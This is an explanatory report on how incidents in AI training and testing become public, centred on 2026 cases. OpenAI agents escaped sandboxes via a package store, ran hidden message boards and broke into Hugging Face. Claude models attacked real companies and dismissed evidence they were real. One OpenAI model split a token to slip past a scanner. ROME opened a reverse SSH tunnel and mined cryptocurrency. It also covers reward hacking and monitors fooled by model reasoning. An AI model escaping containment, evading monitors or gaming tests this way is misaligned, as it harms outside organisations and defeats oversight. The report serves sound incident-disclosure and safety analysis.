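# How incidents in AI training and testing become public

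## Training runs, test runs and what counts as an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI found out that the agents were its own only after this announcement.

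No customer was using these agents, and the model that did most of the work was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Before releasing a model, developers (the companies and research groups that train models) train it, test it and use it internally. During this stage, the developer runs the machines, keeps the logs and employs most of the people who could see something go wrong, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from developers. The July case became public differently because the agents hit a company that was monitoring its own systems and was willing to publish.

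### How a run works

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to tools, such as a command line or a browser, through a program that carries out the commands the model writes. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The model receives its instructions and writes some reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought. It then issues a command, known as a tool call, and the program executes it and returns the result. The model then reasons again, and the loop continues until the agent submits an answer or uses up its budget, which can take days on hard tasks.

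A run's transcript is the stored record of its prompts, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The reasoning, or chain of thought, is usually the place to look for why an agent did something. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces a passage in which an agent wrote during the break-in that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope", and then weighed this against its goal of finding a solution.

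Developers execute the agent's commands in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions away from other systems. Sealing a sandbox completely is difficult because many tasks need something from outside. OpenAI let its agents fetch software packages from an internal store that could reach the internet. The agents found flaws in the store's software that let them send requests out through it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes tests whose prompts stated that the models had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the test environment. They attacked real companies, which they mostly took to be part of the exercise.

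A run counts as training or testing depending on what the developer does with the score. In a training run, the developer uses the score to adjust the model so that behavior that scored well becomes more likely, which is called reinforcement learning. In a test run, the developer uses the score only as a measurement and leaves the model unchanged. Developers also use "training run" to mean the whole process of training a model, which includes a vast number of individual attempts.

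An agent that breaks a rule in a test may do damage, but the model learns nothing from it, whereas in training the model learns from rule-breaking that earns a good score. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes an agent that had to make a post on a locally hosted social media site show a particular time. The interface had no way to set the time, but the agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and received its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing grew more common over part of the training of the model that later led the attack. Agents were especially likely to start probing when the expected tools did not work, and OpenAI concedes that it trains at too large a scale to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way.

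OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a long-running model after limited internal use revealed failures that its existing pre-release tests had not caught.

### Why the usual safeguards are often missing

A released product has several layers of protection. Classifiers block dangerous requests, standing instructions limit what the model may do, and in some products a second model reviews risky commands before they run. Pre-release runs often lack these protections, and for tests there is a good reason. Developers test a model's hacking ability to decide what safeguards it needs, and a filter that refuses hacking tasks would make the model look weaker than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic both give this reason. Anthropic adds that leaving the safeguards off is safe only if the test environment really contains the model.

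The argument justifies switching off a filter that would block the task, but it is a poor justification for leaving out a monitor that reads the transcript and alerts a person, since an alert by itself does not change the score. OpenAI already used monitors that read chains of thought on much of its training and most of its internal coding work, but they were not running on these tests in July. OpenAI now requires them whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. It also estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, made after it had studied the incident and improved its monitoring.

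### Incidents, near misses, cheating and misuse

An incident is an event in which an agent, during training or testing, acts outside the bounds its operators set or affects systems that were not part of the task. One of Anthropic's cases shows why the definition needs the second condition. The agent had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real company's web domain. It had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company on the internet and got into its database. The prompt had set no limits on where the agent could look, so one can argue about whether it broke any rule, but the event counts as an incident because the real company was not part of the task.

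The definition of an incident does not depend on the model's motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend, because the model may have acted for benign reasons. Finding out why it acted takes an investigation, and nobody investigates an event that has not been counted. Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems, which is an incident whatever the cause. Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It may be right, although one of the models kept attacking after recognising that the target was real.

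Other definitions are based on harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident as an event in which harm occurred, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security reporting for agents. The OECD has a separate category for hazards, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the OECD's monitor of AI events collects both. Harm is an awkward threshold for the pre-release stage. When the July agents got back onto the internet, they first reached a public bug-tracking page. Reading it harmed nobody, but it was the clearest available sign that the sandbox had failed.

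A near miss is an attempt at such an action that caused no outside effect. In May 2026 an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from files on the internet, which it could not reach. It tried and failed to trick the internal package store into fetching them. Later that month other agents succeeded with the same kind of trick. Because the agents behaved much the same on both occasions, near misses are worth recording as evidence about the model, even when the sandbox holds. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends recording the out-of-scope attempt separately from the out-of-scope effect, and notes that this requires a log of how the environment responded to every attempt. An agent can also stop by itself before causing any outside effect. Hindustan Times, in *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about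 AI agents rings true*, reports a case that OpenAI disclosed in November 2026, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

Cheating that stays inside the task is different because it spoils the measurement or the training but does not affect other people's systems. In an example that OpenAI published a decade ago, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the agent earns its score in a way the designers did not intend.

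The July break-in nevertheless began as an attempt to cheat on a test, and it became an incident because the agents went through somebody else's systems to do so. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to care more about learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.)

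Some cases are hard to classify. OpenAI reports that an agent in training, which had to recreate a software library without access to the original, exploited a flaw in the testing set-up to reach the original and copied it. The agent touched nothing outside the exercise, but it gained access that its operators had meant to block, so the event meets the definition of an incident. A developer could just as easily classify it as reward hacking. OpenAI says the boundary is difficult to draw because people often want a capable agent to find shortcuts. Any count of incidents will depend a good deal on how developers classify such cases.

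Misuse by a customer involves a person who wants the harm, such as someone who persuades a released model to ignore its restrictions and directs it at a company's servers. To the victim, this can look exactly like an incident. Hugging Face wondered in its notice whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its restrictions bypassed or an unrestricted, downloadable one. Both guesses assume that an attacker chose the target. *Beyond Predictable Paths* observes that security reporting generally assumes a malicious actor and a victim. In July there was no malicious person, and the people running the agents thought they were running a test.

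### From the event to public knowledge

Six things have to happen before the public can learn of an incident and have grounds to trust the account: a system records the event, someone notices it, someone traces it to an agent, people who can decide what to do hear about it, somebody publishes an account, and an outsider checks that account. These stages can happen in a different order and across several organisations. For example, Hugging Face noticed an intrusion into its systems and published the news before anyone had traced it to OpenAI.

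A developer may keep no transcript of a run, delete the transcript, or keep one with gaps. Most of the transcripts that OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues lacked a small part of the agent's activity, in part because containers had reset during the run, and none had timestamps for individual actions. Agents can also tamper with the record. The investigators found transcripts in which the agent had disguised some of its commands, though only in what looked like small trials. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the investigators' transcripts and those logs are different records.

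Developers produce far more transcripts than people can read, so an incident can go unnoticed even when a transcript records it in full. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April 2026 but came to light in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search old transcripts for incidents that nobody had noticed at the time. The organisations whose systems the agents had reached without permission could not be relied on to notice incidents either, as those that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the activity.

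It can be hard to trace an incident to a particular agent. Hugging Face could see what its intruder did but not whose agent it was. OpenAI was investigating suspicious activity on its own network and at first had no sign that another company was involved. The two companies found the link when they compared stolen credentials. Tracing is harder when agents work through relays and other people's accounts, or when they share logins. Many of OpenAI's runs used the same credential for the package store, so OpenAI could not tell from the login alone which run had done what.

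Warnings about agents' behaviour do not always reach people who can decide what to do. Weeks before the break-in, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realise that the messages existed or understand why they mattered. This can happen when research staff treat a warning as odd model behaviour and security staff treat it as a technical fault. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' actions do not always fit its established categories of safety or security incident, and it is now writing rules on who must be told about what.

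Unless a law compels publication, the developer decides whether to make an incident public. It has commercial and legal reasons not to, and it can also have ethical ones. Anthropic, for example, withheld most of its transcripts to protect the companies its models had attacked. A developer can also tell the affected organisations without telling the public. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to Inc. Russia, the complaint alleges that the company notified organisations whose systems its agents had entered, but that most of these incidents did not become public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, and no court has yet tested the claims. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, had already reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating security incidents on a massive scale.

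A published account is still the developer's version until someone independent has seen the evidence, which the developer controls. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues considerable access, letting them work on its premises with unredacted transcripts and interview its researchers. But it also set the period they could examine, kept the right to redact non-public information, and gave them no way to query the model that had led the attack, which it said was unavailable to its own researchers too. There was so much text that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR wants more access than this in serious cases. Its requests, listed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, include letting outside researchers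 run every model involved and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour.

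## How developers discover incidents in their own runs

Developers have found incidents in their own runs in three main ways: security software raises an alert, a system breaks and staff investigate, or the developer searches stored transcripts for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had several alerts and an outage before it understood what its agents were doing. Anthropic found all of its known cases by searching old transcripts.

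### What alerts, breakdowns and reviews pick up

Security alerts come from software that monitors network traffic, logins and similar signals, and notifies someone when a pattern looks unusual. The alerts are fast, and nobody has to read a transcript. But the software reacts only to patterns that somebody thought to describe, and companies install it mainly to protect their own systems. In OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face incident, all the alerts concerned activity inside OpenAI's network, and none concerned the traffic its agents sent to Hugging Face. Alerts are also harder to interpret during hacking tests, because an agent told to break into a machine produces much the same signals as an intruder.

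A breakdown gets attention because people cannot work until somebody fixes it. But it reveals only activity heavy or clumsy enough to damage something the developer depends on. The people who respond are also in a hurry to restore the service, so they may repair the fault without investigating further. When something breaks inside a test, often nobody responds. In three of Anthropic's four known cases, the agent went looking elsewhere after it could not reach or solve its intended target. In one of those three, the target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours. Nobody investigated at the time, presumably because agents ordinarily fail some hard tasks.

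A retrospective review can find anything the transcripts record, including an attack that set off no alarm and broke nothing. It often happens months after the incident, too late to prevent the damage. Its results depend on which transcripts the developer searches, what the developer searches for, and the reader, which is usually another AI model. Spot checks are likely to miss rare incidents. Anthropic's July search found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, so a person who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one.

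### OpenAI's warning signs, May to early July

The timeline in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 is the fullest account of what the company knew. OpenAI compiled it with hindsight, so it lists the signals that turned out to matter and omits the harmless ones its staff were dealing with in the same weeks.

On May 8, an agent tried and failed to fetch files through the internal package store. On May 12, another agent in training found that it lacked a file for its task and left a note in the store asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents came across such notes the next day and began leaving their own, and the store became a message board. OpenAI gives no indication that anyone noticed at the time. The agents needed only their shared login to leave notes, so there was no break-in for security software to detect.

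On May 26 agents used the store to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time the internal team saw the messages and the unauthorised internet access, so people at OpenAI already knew that agents were communicating across runs and that the sandbox was not fully containing them. OpenAI does not identify the team, say whom the team told, or explain why the observation went no further. The company is now writing reporting rules, which suggests that no existing rule clearly covered this case. The team may have had no obvious place to report it.

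On the same day, agents in an unrelated research workload found Hugging Face users' login tokens exposed on the internet. They used these tokens without authorisation to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small program there. This happened seven weeks before Hugging Face announced an intrusion, and OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed it at the time. OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the July break-in.

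OpenAI also monitored model behaviour unevenly. In an August post, it wrote that it had concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and on reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. The first notes on the message board came from training runs. OpenAI does not say in its technical report whether monitors covered those runs or flagged anything.

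The next clear signal came a month later, on June 27, when a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Agents taking the test had gained administrator control of the package store by June 26. Responders also found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

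OpenAI does not give the reason for this advice. Scanning networks is normal behaviour in a hacking test, so the staff may have thought a capable agent was doing what the test asked for. They also seem not to have known that the agents controlled the store, since OpenAI reports evidence of this only from its investigation on July 5. Even so, the advice looks wrong given what the responders knew. Agents that share information across separate runs make the test's results unreliable, and agents that can use a supporting service to move through the network have got past at least part of their sandbox.

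The agents carried on for another week, until their heavy use of the store made it unavailable late on July 4. An alert followed on July 5, and this time the responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and rebuilt the service. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

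This was a competent response to a software vulnerability. But the leaders in charge still did not know about the message board, so the outage looked like a technical fault with a technical fix. The June responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen it in May. OpenAI has not described how the information got lost between these groups.

OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and on July 8 they set up a new message board by a different method. The repair had closed particular routes, but the agents still tended to look for such routes. The research model that later led the attack had been in training in the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI later found that its training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents.

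### The intrusion and the link to OpenAI

Between July 11 and July 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's reconstruction, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI did not notice, and its table of key events contains no alert between July 5 and July 19, even though the agents also regained administrator control of OpenAI's own package store on July 13. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning if they had been running on these tests.

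Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was monitoring its own systems for intrusions. It explained in its July 16 post that it uses a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise, and that a combination of signals exposed the attack. It then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what the intruder had done, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models for this, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, so it switched to a model it could download and run on its own machines.

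The attack took place over a weekend. Among other improvements, Hugging Face announced that serious alerts would now reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, so its response to this attack may have been slower than it wanted. By July 16 it had closed the routes the intruder had used and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it could not say whose AI agents had carried it out. This was still not publicly known on July 20, when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

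After reading the announcement, OpenAI thought it might be a victim, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On July 20, Hugging Face told OpenAI that Hugging Face's investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's package store. Neither company has made clear whether anyone recognised the name before then.

An alert about activity that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to the answer. On July 19, its security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the package store. Agents in further test runs were breaking into OpenAI's own cloud systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

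While cleaning up, the responders examined files that agents had stored in an outside account and found Hugging Face credentials among them. On July 20 they contacted Hugging Face so it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to a break-in on its own systems, so both companies realized they might be investigating the same event. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible and announced this publicly on July 21.

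OpenAI might have worked this out even if Hugging Face had published nothing, because the July 19 alert did not depend on the announcement and the stolen credentials would have led to the same phone call. But OpenAI got that alert only because agents had also attacked its own systems. If the agents had attacked only Hugging Face, nothing in the timeline suggests that OpenAI would have found out by itself. OpenAI did not at first disclose when it had found out, and Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, still listed the date as undisclosed on July 29. She argued that if the company had been fully unaware of what its agents were doing, this cast doubt on its ability to monitor them.

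OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Missing a sign and failing to act on it call for different remedies. People at OpenAI saw the signals of late May, June 27 and July 5, and the June responders understood roughly what the agents were doing. More detectors would have helped little in those weeks, because the information did not reach anyone who both understood it and had the authority to stop the tests. Nobody detected the break-in itself while it was happening, and better monitoring could have changed the outcome there.

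### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

Anthropic began its search on July 23 because of OpenAI's announcement, not because of an alert or a breakdown. It wanted to know whether Claude had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. It soon found transcripts in which Claude might have been online, and it stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By July 24 it had identified three incidents. On July 27 it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, and it published its account on July 30.

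The search covered 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Anthropic judged that Claude could have obtained internet access. The incidents occurred in six of them. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped after concluding that the company was real.

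The earliest incidents had gone unnoticed since April, yet all three came to light within two days, so the evidence was evidently not hard to find once someone looked. Anthropic accepts that it could have exposed the problem earlier by checking the internet connections before the tests, monitoring the logs during them, or reading the transcripts more thoroughly. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a fair reading of the public evidence, since a competitor's disclosure prompted the search.

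The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed nothing either. The malicious package is a partial exception, since PyPI's automatic defences removed it within an hour. Anthropic believes that the 15 systems that ran it all belonged to security firms, which install new packages to inspect them. These outside defences treated the package as malware, and Anthropic gives no sign that anyone traced it to a test of an AI model. In the meantime, Claude had used credentials leaked by one of the security firms to get into that firm's database.

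The July search was also limited to unintended internet access during cybersecurity tests, and did not cover training runs or other kinds of test. An agent that had interfered with another run, or with Anthropic's internal systems, without going online would not have met its criteria.

### The fourth incident

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a further case from January, three months before the earliest incident in the July post. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable during a hacking exercise. It recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to abandon it, but the command for giving up failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test program. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Meanwhile it searched for other machines, got into one belonging to a third party, collected more credentials and read one person's personal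 information. The run ended when the model used up its text budget.

Anthropic found the January incident in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate the first three incidents. It noticed that its July search had missed a set of transcripts, which also turned out to come from runs with internet access, and it found the incident when it scanned them. Anthropic says it had relied on an agentic search in July, in which AI agents decide which parts of the material to examine, because it wanted to disclose quickly.

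The January run met the July search's criterion, so the search should have found it. The run was a cybersecurity test with live internet access, the same firm had built the environment, and the agent got out by the same route as the internal research model in one of the July cases. Anthropic had good reason to hurry because the affected organisations needed to know, and it notified them within four days of starting to look. But it could have published its first results with a warning that its list of runs might be incomplete. The July post included only a general statement that Anthropic would update it if details changed, and most readers would have taken the search to be complete.

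Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning runs, many tests outside cybersecurity, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. A first pass selected the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and, in Anthropic's words, "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

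This makes another case as serious as the first four less likely, but the wording allows for milder ones, and Anthropic gives no count of them. Finding the known cases again is a fairly weak test of the method, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the scan. Like the July search, this one started from signs of internet access, so it did not cover every kind of incident. A developer also may not have the transcripts of tests that others run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. That case became known because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported it from its own testing.

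The two companies' cases suggest that runs on broken or impossible tasks are a better place to start looking. A developer can list such tasks without reading any of the model's reasoning. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of ExploitGym, and that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Anthropic's January agent tried to give up eight times, so a search for runs with failed attempts to quit would have found that incident.

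### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic viewed its cases as closer to operational failure than to misalignment. In its view, people had set up the tests wrongly, and the models had behaved more or less reasonably given what they had been told.

Much in the July post supports this. The prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target did not by itself prove that something was wrong. The models used basic techniques, did not deliberately try to escape, and kept working on their assigned task. The internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it identified its target as real.

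The same post also contains evidence against it. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. It needed a phone number to register an account, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. Anthropic conceded that these efforts "fall short of ideal behavior", whatever the model believed.

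Anthropic changed its assessment in September, after more analysis. It now describes the models' behaviour as misaligned in two respects: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued the task recklessly. It also says that it should not have used what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The new evidence comes largely from experiments in which researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen step, changed some of the information in it and let the model continue many times. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it said that the target might be real in about 11% of continuations. Stronger signs of a real internet raised that share to 88%, but the model still went ahead in about 45% of continuations, roughly as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was connected to a live machine on the public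 internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. These copies took 79% of the results as signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident.

The experiments also weakened the best evidence for the July view. When researchers replayed the internal research model from the point where it had stopped its attack, it stopped again within ten steps in only 5.5% of attempts. It may therefore have stopped by luck the first time, although a model with a small chance of stopping at each step could still stop eventually.

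The results for Opus 4.7 give the operational explanation more support. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays, and evidence that the company was real made hardly any difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining activity was harmless reading of pages and data. An explicit prohibition from the test's operator cut the rate to zero. A clear statement of what the test allowed would probably have prevented that attack. All these figures come from edited transcripts, and Anthropic used AI models to grade many of the results, so the differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

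The faulty set-up explains how the agents reached real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising one, or why Mythos 5 dismissed nearly all the evidence it saw. Anthropic now believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and also that Claude should behave well when isolation fails. It says it trained the final version of Mythos 5 without some exercises on respecting limits, partly because employees found the model more usable without them. It considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

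Misleading reasoning of this kind also makes incidents harder to find, because automatic monitors read the same text that misled Anthropic in July. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions, on the Mythos 5 transcript. It flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to classify them as allowed. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

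## What developers publish in system cards, papers and incident reports

A developer can disclose an incident in a new model's system card, a research paper or a separate report. The choice affects how soon outsiders learn of the incident, because a system card comes out with the model and a paper comes out when the research is finished. It also affects how much they learn, because a card or paper about something else may cover the incident in one paragraph.

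### System cards

A system card describes how a developer tested a model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. The staff who ran the tests supply the results, and outside evaluators sometimes contribute findings. The developer edits the document, decides what goes in and publishes it with the model. The card exists to explain a release, so an incident is likely to appear only if the developer thinks it helps readers understand that model.

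An early example is OpenAI's September 2024 system card for o1, its first reasoning model. In one hacking exercise, the model had to break into a program meant to run in a container, a sealed-off environment for running software, but a fault in the test set-up had stopped the container from starting. The model scanned the network and found that a second fault had exposed the control interface of the machine that ran the containers. It used this interface to start a new copy of the broken container with a command that printed the answer.

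OpenAI called this behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expected from a model. It also said the episode had elements of power-seeking, because the model gathered more access when its goal proved impossible and used that access to reach the goal another way. The host machine was not part of the exercise, so the event counts as an incident in this report. It shares the main features of the 2026 cases: a task the agent could not solve as intended, an unsecured supporting service, and an agent that found another way to complete the task. OpenAI reported it as an anecdote about a single attempt in the discussion of its cybersecurity tests, and did not say how often such things happened.

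Developers publish system cards when they release models, so the cards leave out two kinds of incident. The first is any incident involving a model that is never released, such as the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The second is any incident the developer discovers after publishing the card. In August, Anthropic discovered the January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, months after it had released that model. A developer can revise an old card or mention the incident in the card for a later model, but people who read the original have no reason to look again.

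OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it had often held back findings about misalignment until it could publish several in one report or add them to a new model's system card, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It described its disclosures as ad hoc and less frequent than ideal.

On paper, OpenAI already had a separate procedure for serious events. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has one chapter on reporting about models and a separate part on critical safety incidents, which covers detection, investigation and external reporting. But external reporting can mean a notice to a regulator, which the public may never see.

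### ROME: an incident in a technical paper

On December 31, 2025, a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba published a long paper about ROME, an open-source agent for programming tasks. *Let It Flow* (Weixun Wang and colleagues, 2025) mostly explains the software the team built to train ROME on more than a million recorded runs, but partway through, it also describes an incident.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers, and the team held an urgent meeting. The alerts were for attempts to reach machines on the internal network and for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated them as an ordinary security problem, suspecting that the rules for outgoing traffic were wrong or that someone had broken in.

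The violations recurred across several runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its records of the training runs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with runs in which the agent was using tools and executing code. The logs of those runs showed the agent issuing the commands that caused the traffic.

This was a good investigation, and it depended on usable timestamps in both records. The firewall showed that a server was misbehaving but not why. The training logs contained the commands, but they had raised no alarm. Without timestamps in both, the team would have had to search the training logs without knowing which commands to look for. The transcripts that OpenAI gave to the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had no timestamps for individual actions, which would make it much harder to match them to other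 records.

Wang and colleagues report that, in one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection from a machine inside the network to an address outside it. Such a tunnel lets someone at the outside address send commands back in, and a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on the team's graphics processors, which were meant for training. The agent was not prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require them.

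The paper attributes these actions to reinforcement learning and calls them side effects of letting an agent use tools on its own. That may be right, but the paper reports no experiment to support it. Mining earns no score on a programming task, so it is not obvious why training would have encouraged it. The paper also does not reproduce the model's reasoning, which might have helped explain the actions.

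The paper also leaves out when the incident happened, how many runs were involved, how long the mining lasted and who controlled the outside address. The researchers went back through the logs of their entire dataset and analyzed them statistically, but they published only the resulting categories, without the counts. Elsewhere in the paper, they advertise the sandbox software for its strong isolation and its limits on each sandbox's network access. They do not explain how the agent got a connection out despite those limits, which is probably what other developers would most want to know.

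The account takes up a few paragraphs in a section on training data, about 15 pages into a paper of more than 30. It explains why the team created new examples to teach the agent safe behaviour. The abstract mentions safety only as something the team checks in its data, so it gives no hint of the incident. The paper also reports that ROME was already running in a product.

News organisations noticed in March 2026, more than two months later. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that neither the researchers nor Alibaba had immediately responded to requests for comment. The article called the mining an attempt, but its headline said the agent had started mining. The paper partly supports both versions, because the firewall detected only traffic consistent with mining, but the authors later write that they observed mining itself.

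The team deserves credit for disclosing the incident, since no outsider appears to have known about it. But the disclosure is in the middle of a technical paper. Although anyone could find it there, security staff at other developers, who would have been interested in the firewall alerts, have little reason to read about how a programming agent's training data was put together.

### Separate incident reports

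Developers can publish a separate report without waiting for a release, and it can cover an incident at greater length. Anthropic's July 30 post is one example. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published a report about the long-running model whose internal use it had paused.

OpenAI had designed that model to work on its own for very long periods, and had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the submission.

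OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen and used the method, and six later record entries cite it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest, produced one of those entries and credited the idea to OpenAI's submission. The incident therefore left a public trace before OpenAI explained it, but nobody could have learned from the submission alone that an agent had broken out of a sandbox to make it.

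In a second case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that scored them. A scanner detected a login token in the model's code and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the code was running, so the whole token was never visible to the scanner. It stated in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

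These descriptions are specific enough for another developer to test for the same behaviour, but much less useful for judging how serious the problem was. OpenAI does not give the dates of the incidents, their total or the number of sessions. It writes that its new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions when it replayed a small set of earlier cases, but gives no figures. By July 20, it had been restoring access for several weeks, so it had kept the incidents private for at least that long.

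The post presents the episode mainly as evidence that gradual, monitored use works. The newsletter thezvi, which praised the post as candid, reported that OpenAI kept it off its official account for fear that people would see it as hype. The next day, OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentioned the GitHub incident as background.

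OpenAI had not yet published a rule for deciding which events to report. It promised one in early September, after outside researchers published evidence that its agents had filled a dormant German wiki with thousands of posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. According to Fortune (2026), the company argued that the episode resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

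There was no common standard, but Anthropic had published its July account without one. The argument about resemblance implies that a developer should publish one example of each kind of behaviour and leave out the repeats. That rule is useful to researchers who want to know what models can do, but of little use to anyone who wants to know whether the behaviour is becoming more common or whose systems it has affected.

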